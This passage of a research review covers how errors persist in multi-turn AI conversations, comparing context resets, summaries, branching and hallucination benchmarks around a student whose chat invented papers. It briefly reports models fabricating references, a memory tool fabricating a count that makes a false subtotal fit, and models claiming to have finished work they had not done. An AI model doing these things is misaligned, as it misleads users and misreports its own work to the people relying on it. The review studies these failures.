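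### Rebuilding the request from the user's messages

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes AC3, a method for removing a model's errors from a conversation without losing its useful work. Before the model replies, a second model, the analyser, works in three steps:

1. It reads the system prompt and the user's messages, but not the model's replies, and writes one complete specification of the task. If the user has changed a requirement, it uses the latest version.
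2. It reads the specification and the whole conversation, then lists what the model got right and where its work conflicts with the specification.
3. It edits the context. Depending on the version of AC3, it adds its analysis to the conversation, replaces the conversation with the specification and the correct work, or has a model rewrite the conversation.

The default version, called gated reset, replaces the conversation only if the analyser finds a problem. It usually skips the user's first two messages and resets a conversation at most three times.

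The researchers tested it on four of the tasks that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces. GPT-5-mini received the same recorded conversations in each condition and rewrote only the final reply. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| What the model read | Maths | Code | Databases | Calls to other software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 60.0 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 34.8 |
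| User's messages only | 85.0 | 73.7 | 32.0 | 82.6 |
| Context edited by AC3 | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.7 | 61.3 |
| Share of the gap that AC3 closed | 80% | 84% | More than all | 55% |

The user's messages contain the whole task here, so leaving out the model's replies loses nothing. The second row is therefore close to the best one could expect. AC3 closed 55–84% of the gap on three tasks and did better on the fourth than using the user's messages alone.

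Each column covers only 19 to 25 problems, chosen because GPT-5-mini had failed them most often, so some of the improvement could be chance. The researchers therefore tested the version without limits on resets on complete sets of problems, using GPT-5.4-mini. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 75.7% on 107 database problems and from 83% to 92% on 100 code problems, so both tasks showed a real gain.

The maths result is weaker. In a test with three other models, 47% of the analyser's maths outputs already contained the answer. Without those cases, AC3 brought no improvement, so the analyser may have been solving the maths problems itself.

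### Summaries that pass the error on

On the same 107 database problems, the researchers also had a model summarise the conversation faithfully after each turn. Accuracy was 53.3% in one run and 47.7% in another, no better than the 56.1% with the full conversation. When they told the summariser to preserve content and did not ask it to look for errors, it did not point out any mistake by the model in its 340 summaries. If a conversation contains a false statement, a faithful summary will probably contain it too.

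Asking the summariser to be critical may not be enough, because the old replies can mislead it too. When the researchers gave the analyser the model's replies to use in writing the specification, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on maths and from 53% to 11% on code. Both scores were below those for the unedited conversation. Giving the analyser the full conversation and telling it to separate the user's requirements from the model's assumptions also did worse than hiding the replies, although the samples were small.

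When the old chat consolidates the user's requirements, as Laban and colleagues advise, the model reads its own false replies as it writes. It is safer to paste only the user's messages into a new chat and ask for the consolidated prompt there.

AC3 also loses most of the model's good work. The researchers tested which passages in old replies mattered by running the final turn with and without each one. Of the 66 passages they could trace through the edit, a reset kept only five. It removed all seven harmful passages and all the useful ones. They conclude that the improvement comes from rebuilding the request rather than from sorting good passages from bad.

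The method can also miss papers that the model invented for the student. The analyser checks the model's work against what the user asked for, and an invented paper can have the right topic, date and format. The student's objection would expose the first false paper, but the analyser would need a database to find the second, because nothing in her messages would expose it.

### When only the model's side holds the facts

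Removing the model's replies works badly when later messages depend on them. The researchers tested this with τ²-bench, a simulated telephone company where an agent (a model that can use software tools) has to fix a customer's phone. They used 19 tasks and ran each three times. The scores, out of 100, were:

| What the agent read | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 68.4 | 70.2 | 78.9 |
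| User's messages only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full conversation plus AC3's analysis | 47.4 | 50.9 | 57.9 |
| Gated reset | 57.9 | 57.9 | 71.9 |
| Rewritten conversation | 47.4 | 57.9 | 66.7 |

Every model scored zero when given only the user's messages. For example, a customer might report that the internet has stopped working, and the agent might run a check that shows mobile data is off. That result is recorded only on the agent's side of the conversation, so if the software removes it, the agent keeps repeating the check until it runs out of permitted steps. In the split maths problems, by contrast, the user supplied every number.

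No form of AC3 beat the full conversation, though the gated reset's shortfall of 7 to 12 points could be due to chance. Adding the analysis removed nothing and still lowered every score, so lost information isn't the whole explanation. There may also have been few errors for AC3 to fix. One of the researchers read 11 of the failures GPT-5-mini made when given the full conversation, and attributed only one to misleading earlier text.

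A user who turns on web search is in a similar position to the agent, because the pages the model found are in the model's part of the conversation. She should save the links and passages she relies on before starting again.

### A wrong total without its prices

Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, studied what happens when a note carries a wrong conclusion into a new session. He gave models 32 arithmetic problems and planted a false intermediate figure in each. After several turns that built on the error, he reduced the session to a short note and opened a new session containing only that note. He then told the model which part was wrong, but not the right answer.

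In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. The correct total is 7 × 4 + 9 × 2 = 28 + 18 = $46. The planted error is a pens subtotal of $27, so the model arrives at 28 + 27 = $55. In the new session, the user says the pens subtotal is wrong and asks the model to recheck it.

If the note contains only "The total is $55", the model can't act on this correction, because the note doesn't include how many pens there were or what they cost. If the note lists the quantities and prices instead, the model can multiply 9 by 2, add 28 and get $46. Kwon recommends keeping the source and dropping the conclusion when there isn't room for both, because the model can calculate the total from the quantities and prices but can't recover them from the total.

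The results, in percentages, were:

| What the note contained | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong | Grok 4.3: correct | Grok 4.3: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the total nor the prices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the wrong total | 0 | 17 | 0 | 57 |
| The quantities and prices | 99 | At most 1 | 100 | 0 |

In the remaining cases, the models abstained. Padding the wrong total with neutral text didn't help, so the note's content mattered, not its length. On this test, a bad summary was worse than none, because both models always abstained when the note was empty but gave some false answers when it contained the wrong total.

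Four of the eight models Kwon tested gave more wrong answers with the bad note than with the empty one. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, abstained with both notes. But when the answer format required a number, GPT-5.4 returned the old wrong total 72% of the time, Claude Opus 85% and Claude Sonnet 100%. A prompt that demands three references also leaves the model no way to decline, so the student should keep her line telling the model to say so if there are none.

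Kwon wrote these notes himself to make the contrast clear. He also tested tools that developers use. With a running summary from LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, Llama answered correctly 38% of the time when Llama wrote the summary and 88% when Claude Sonnet did. Sonnet's summaries kept the prices more often. Mem0 did much worse, at 9–12%, partly because its notes contained an average of 38 numbers that had not appeared in the first session. Some were correct calculations, but others were fabricated, including a pen count that made the false subtotal add up.

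Arithmetic suits this method because the right answer follows from a few short facts. The student can't calculate who wrote a paper, but she can still keep the source of each claim. If she keeps the PubMed records in her notes, she can settle a later doubt about an author's name without another search, which she couldn't do if she had written only "two papers confirmed".

### Condensing, refactoring and branching

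*MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tries to shorten a conversation without losing what the model needs. After every four exchanges, a second model condenses the conversation in the background. Its prompt contains worked examples of when to keep the user's exact words, when to merge messages and when to drop them. A separate check skips the condensation when the user has written a lot and the model's replies keep returning to the same details.

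The condensed version made the history much shorter with little effect on performance. On split maths problems, it cut the average history by 72%, from 1,260 tokens to 354, and accuracy went from 83.5% to 84.8%. Over all ten test sets, the difference was not statistically significant. Without the check for dense conversations, however, the score for captioning tables fell by half. Singh and colleagues also tried a plain summary, which often left out important instructions from the user.

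Their method saves space but does not look for errors. The AC3 researchers' own version changed only 6 of the 107 database conversations, because most were too short to trigger it. When they made it run after every two exchanges, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 47.7%. The student's false papers appeared in the first two replies, so this method would not have changed them either.

In *ACR*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a trained model to choose how to edit the conversation in each situation. The model can summarise the history, filter out irrelevant text, correct a false statement in place, go back to the point before a mistake, add a reasoning step, or repeat an important instruction at the end. It can also leave the conversation unchanged.

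Correcting a statement in place is closest to what the student needs, because it removes the false version from the context. But it depends on an outside verifier to find the error. With Qwen2.5-7B answering, the full system gave the exact expected answer to 35.1% of questions in HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from several documents. This fell to 21.3% without the trained chooser and to 24.5% without the trained editor. We can't tell how much correcting false statements contributed, because those comparisons don't separate the six edits. Shen and colleagues did not test the system on agents that use tools.

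Branching lets the user choose what to keep. Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025), in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, built a tool that saves a conversation at a chosen point, lets the user explore ideas in separate branches, and can copy selected messages back. They wrote 30 software scenarios in which a developer explained a problem, explored three unrelated topics, and then asked a final question about the problem. They compared keeping the unrelated topics in the conversation with putting them in separate branches.

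Branching cut the context for the final question from 31 messages to 13. The average quality score rose from 8.46 to 8.67 out of 10 (2.5%), though GPT-4 both wrote and scored the answers. The gains were mainly in focus and in the use of relevant earlier discussion. Accuracy rose by only 0.4%, which was not statistically significant.

The detours in these scenarios were irrelevant but not false, so the study provides little evidence about fabrication. Its designers also knew in advance which messages to leave out, whereas the student learns that a paper is false only after it appears in the conversation.

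### Automatic summaries in developers' tools

Some software now shortens conversations automatically, a process developers often call compaction. OpenHands, a platform for building coding agents, does this when the history passes a set size. According to its documentation, it replaces part of the history with a summary written by a language model. Developers can change how this works or write their own version.

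Oracle offers a similar feature, OCI-STM, and reports a task success rate of 82.25% with it, compared with 78.98% with the full history and 76.20% with a simple summary. These are the vendor's own figures, and Singh and colleagues also work at Oracle, so the two sets of results are not independent. Both indicate that a plain summary can be worse than no summary.

OpenHands starts summarising when a conversation gets long, not when the model makes a mistake. A false statement in a short chat therefore stays in the conversation, and one in a long chat may go into the summary. Users of such tools should keep important requirements and checked facts outside the conversation so they can paste them in again.

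### A new prompt for the student

Before she closes the old chat, the student can sort its contents:

| Material in the old chat | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Her requirements | Copy them from her own messages |
| Corrections she made | Restate them as requirements |
| The two real references | Copy the PubMed records, not the chat's version |
| Search results | Copy the relevant records or passages with their links |
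| Conclusions the model reached | Keep them only if she has checked a source, and include the source |
| The model's replies and apologies | Leave them out |
| The request for three papers | Leave out the number |
| The two invented papers | Leave them out, along with any findings that the chat attributed to them |

For example, if she had told the model in the old chat that she didn't mean naps after the shift, the new prompt should say "naps taken during the shift". The model then gets the requirement without the misunderstanding that led to it.

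She then runs a new PubMed search and writes:

> I need peer-reviewed papers, published since 2015, on whether short naps reduce medication errors among nurses on night shift.
>
> I already have these two papers: (the PubMed records of the two real papers)
>
> Here are the results of a new PubMed search: (the records, with abstracts)
>
> Using only these results, list any other papers that meet all my requirements. Copy the authors, title, journal, year and DOI exactly from each record, and quote the sentence in the abstract that mentions medication errors. If none qualifies, say so.

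The two real papers are there so that the model doesn't offer them again. The quoted sentence lets her quickly check that each new paper is relevant.

### Whether to name the false papers

The new prompt doesn't tell the model to avoid the two invented papers. Such a warning could stop the model from repeating them exactly, but in Shnaidman's experiment, calling an option wrong still left models slightly more likely to choose it.

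Kwon found a similar but smaller risk. When a note contained the old wrong total as well as the quantities and prices, Llama-3.1-8B recovered the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 100% when the note omitted the total. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus got every answer right with either note. So the risk may be small for a strong model that has good evidence. But Kwon's note presented the wrong total as a conclusion and did not warn against it.

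The AC3 experiments offer weak evidence in the same direction. The model scored 63% on code and 40% on databases when only the specification was added to the conversation, and 53% and 32% when the addition also listed what it had got right and wrong. Each difference is two problems in a single run, and the longer addition contained more than the errors, so the errors may not explain the lower scores.

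None of these experiments tested an instruction to avoid a named false reference, so they can't settle the question. The student loses little by leaving the names out, because she would recognise either paper if the model suggested it again. If she has cited a false paper in a draft and wants the model to remove it, she has to name it, but she can do that in a separate chat to keep the name out of her search for new papers.

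## Do the results hold for current models and open-ended answers?

The student is probably using a newer model than most of these researchers did. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The largest model Shnaidman tested had only 14 billion parameters. The student also wants a written answer, whereas many of the experiments asked for a sum, a database query or a multiple-choice letter.

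Some findings should hold for any model, because a full reset always removes the old text and a self-check never adds information. The sizes of the effects are less certain, because a newer model may follow a verbal reset better, catch more of its own errors or be less influenced by an earlier false reply.

### Fabrications over three replies

HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, resembles the student's situation more than most tests do, because the models write free-form answers and make their own errors. After each model answered an opening question, another language model played the user and wrote two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three replies. Every question included a request for in-text citations.

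For law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations each and had an automated judge check up to five claims per reply against the cited works. For programming, the judge marked a whole reply as a hallucination if it used a software package or function that did not exist. The hallucination rates, in percentages, were:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
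|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Most of these failures were misattributed claims rather than invented works. When GPT-5.2 answered research questions without search, 28.1% of its claims had a faulty reference, and 73.8% attributed something to a source that did not support it. With search, these figures fell to 6.4% and 51.6%. The 28.1% overstates how often the model invented works, because the judge also counted a real paper's reference as faulty if a detail such as the year was wrong.

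In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the course of the conversation. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes. To support this, they counted how many false references from the first reply came back later, using the research questions:

| Model | False references in the first reply | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
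| GPT-5 with thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

GPT-5.2 gave far fewer false references than GPT-5 but repeated twice as many. The repeat rate was lower with thinking for GPT-5.2 and higher for GPT-5, but chance could explain either difference. Thinking removed the effect of earlier errors in the running-sum experiment, but that finding may not extend to references.

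The simulated user never objected to a reference and could even ask a follow-up question about a false one. The student did object, which should make the model less likely to repeat the same false reference. Her second false paper was new, so this count of repeats would have missed it.

The rise in later replies may also come from the questions themselves. In programming, hallucination rates fell over the conversation, and Fan and colleagues suggest that later questions were narrower and left less room for invention. In law or medicine, a narrower question may instead require a more obscure fact, which could raise the rate. Asking the same follow-up questions in fresh chats would show how much of the rise came from the conversation, but the researchers do not report such a test.

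### Short questions and long answers

Fan and colleagues also asked the models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real papers and artworks and others about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and tended to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to guess about an obscure work because it has seen traces of it, while it has usually seen nothing of an invented one.

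This is encouraging for the hidden-draft check, but the researchers chose the invented titles in this test. The student's false titles came from a model, which may be more likely to treat them as real. The model may also give the wrong authors for an obscure real paper, so a mismatch still doesn't prove that a paper is fake.

Models abstained much more often on the short questions than on the long, open-ended ones. A remedy that makes a model say "I don't know" to a single question may therefore be less effective when the user asks for a list or a literature review.

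### Results for the newest models

Developers and testing firms publish results for newer models, mainly from questions asked one at a time. Artificial Analysis (2025), which compares models from different companies, found that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate on its factual test, at 28%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate of 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon a year later, but the test had been revised, so the two figures are hard to compare.

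Carbon scored 54 overall on the test, on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the scale suggests, Carbon got 56–58% right and declined to answer about 40%. Much of its low hallucination rate would then come from declining questions it would probably have got wrong.

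Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show a similar pattern. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results, reports that the model was wrong on 12.1% of difficult factual questions in 12 languages and unsure on 55.2%, so it answered 44.8% and got 27% of those wrong. In a separate test, it rejected false premises 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. A user who wrongly assumes that a paper exists can therefore still mislead a strong model.

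Newer versions are not always more accurate. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering replies. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. Its answers to health questions were about 12% shorter. The increase in errors fits Giskard's finding that demands for brevity make models less reliable, but OpenAI changed the tone as well as the length, so brevity may not be the cause.

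*HalluWorld* (2026) also found little progress on the hardest part of its test, where GPT-5.5 hallucinated 17.1% of the time and the older o3 15.5%. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to claim that it had finished work it had not done. Such claims are fabrications about the model's own actions, so their frequency may not predict how often Astra invents papers.

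### Has the drop in long conversations shrunk?

Laban and colleagues found that models scored 39% lower when users revealed a request piece by piece. When the team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onwards, the drop was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10–20%.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The 39% drop is from the older models' scores with the original instruction to their scores when given it piece by piece. According to The Decoder, the new comparison instead starts from scores with a single prompt that lists all the pieces. The older models scored slightly lower with that list, so their drop from it would be about 36% (1 − 61/95.1).

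*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* reports another repeat of the experiment, with two models from 2026. Averaged over the six tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o in the same repeat. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so the changes in method, which included using a temperature of zero and scoring only the final reply, made a larger difference than the change of model. Comparing models within the repeat is fairer, and Luna lost 5.6 points less than GPT-4o there.

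The same researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had them answer the final message again. On tasks with right or wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 failed conversations (50.9%) but caused 195 of 1,329 successful ones (14.7%) to fail. At these rates, clearing the old replies helps on average if the chance that the conversation has failed is above 0.147/(0.509 + 0.147), or about 22%. The student is above that threshold because she has looked up her papers and knows that her conversation has failed. A user who clears every long conversation as a precaution could lose more correct answers than she gains.

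Those rates vary widely between models and tasks. Clearing the replies lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average score by 14.9 points and the average on programming tasks by 13.3. Some failed conversations would also have succeeded if rerun with their history unchanged. When the researchers reran 60 of the most effective changes to single replies, 17 did not have the same effect every time.

Training can remove much of the drop. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches models to wait until a request is complete before answering. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on requests given piece by piece from 44.7% to 71.7%. If developers adopt such training, consolidating a request will matter less for these tasks. The training wouldn't help the student much, because her first message was already complete.

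### What each experiment tested

The table classifies the main experiments. "Model" in the third column means that nobody planted the error. The last column shows whether the remedy came before or after the first error.

| Study | Models | Who introduced the error | Outcome measured | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar, Sorin and colleagues | Six, including GPT-4o | User | Elaboration on an invented medical detail | Before |
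| Laban and colleagues, restatement test | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | Model | Task score | After |
| Huang, Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 | Model | Accuracy | After |
| Tsui | 14 open models | Experimenter | Correct final answer | After |
| Song | Claude Opus 4.6 | Experimenter | Planted errors found | After |
| Shnaidman | Seven small open models | User | Probability of a wrong option | After |
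| Khalid and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4.1 | Model | Task score | Either |
| *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | Broken links | After |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | Model | Correct reference details | After |
| Masimov and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Model | False medical claims | After |
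| Fan and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and others | Model | False or unsupported claims | Before |
| Zhang and colleagues | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | Model | Accuracy and false supporting claims | Before |
| Sadi and colleagues | Three open models | Model | Later false claims | After |
| Sinha, Arun and colleagues | Qwen3 and others | Experimenter | Accuracy of a running sum | After |
| Huang, Choshen and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and three open models | Model | Answer quality and carryover | After |
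| AC3 | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and others | Model | Task score | After |
| Kwon | Eight, including GPT-5.4 | Experimenter | Correct, wrong or no answer | After |

Only four of these studies tested a remedy on leading commercial models' own errors and checked the results against sources: the link-checking study and those by Rao and Callison-Burch, Masimov and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues. In all four, the remedy was outside evidence. The experiments on resets mostly measured task scores or used planted errors, so they provide less direct evidence about the student's case.

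### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare the four remedies on current models after they had fabricated something on their own. None of the studies in the table does this, and no other published experiment that does has turned up. It could work like this:

1. Ask a current model for papers on thousands of narrow topics, and look up every reference it gives.
2. Keep the conversations that contain an invented paper.
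3. Assign each one at random to a plain objection, a restatement, a request for self-correction, a context reset or outside evidence.
4. Look up the references in the next reply. Count old false papers, new false papers, suitable real papers and refusals separately.

The plain objection is the comparison group, since some second attempts would succeed whatever the user wrote.

Suppose 30% of replies to a plain objection contain a false paper and a remedy reduces this to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

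*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290 conversations.

Five groups need 1,450 failed conversations. If the model invents a paper in 35% of its first replies, the researchers have to send about 4,100 requests to collect them. Testing four remedies against the same comparison group also increases the risk that at least one will appear to work by chance, and a standard correction for this raises the required group size to about 410 conversations. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 30% to 25%, would take about 1,250 conversations per group even without the correction.

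Checking the answers would be most of the work. Two postgraduate students needed about 10 hours to extract and check the claims in 10 HalluHard replies. Software can do much of this. The verdicts of Fan and colleagues' automated judge matched the students' on 97% of references, but on only 88% of judgements about whether a source supported the claim.

Researchers would need fewer conversations if they copied each failed one into all five groups, which would also make the groups equally difficult. That works when software plays the user, but a real user can try only one remedy first, so a trial with people would need random assignment. Such a trial would also show how often people notice a false paper.
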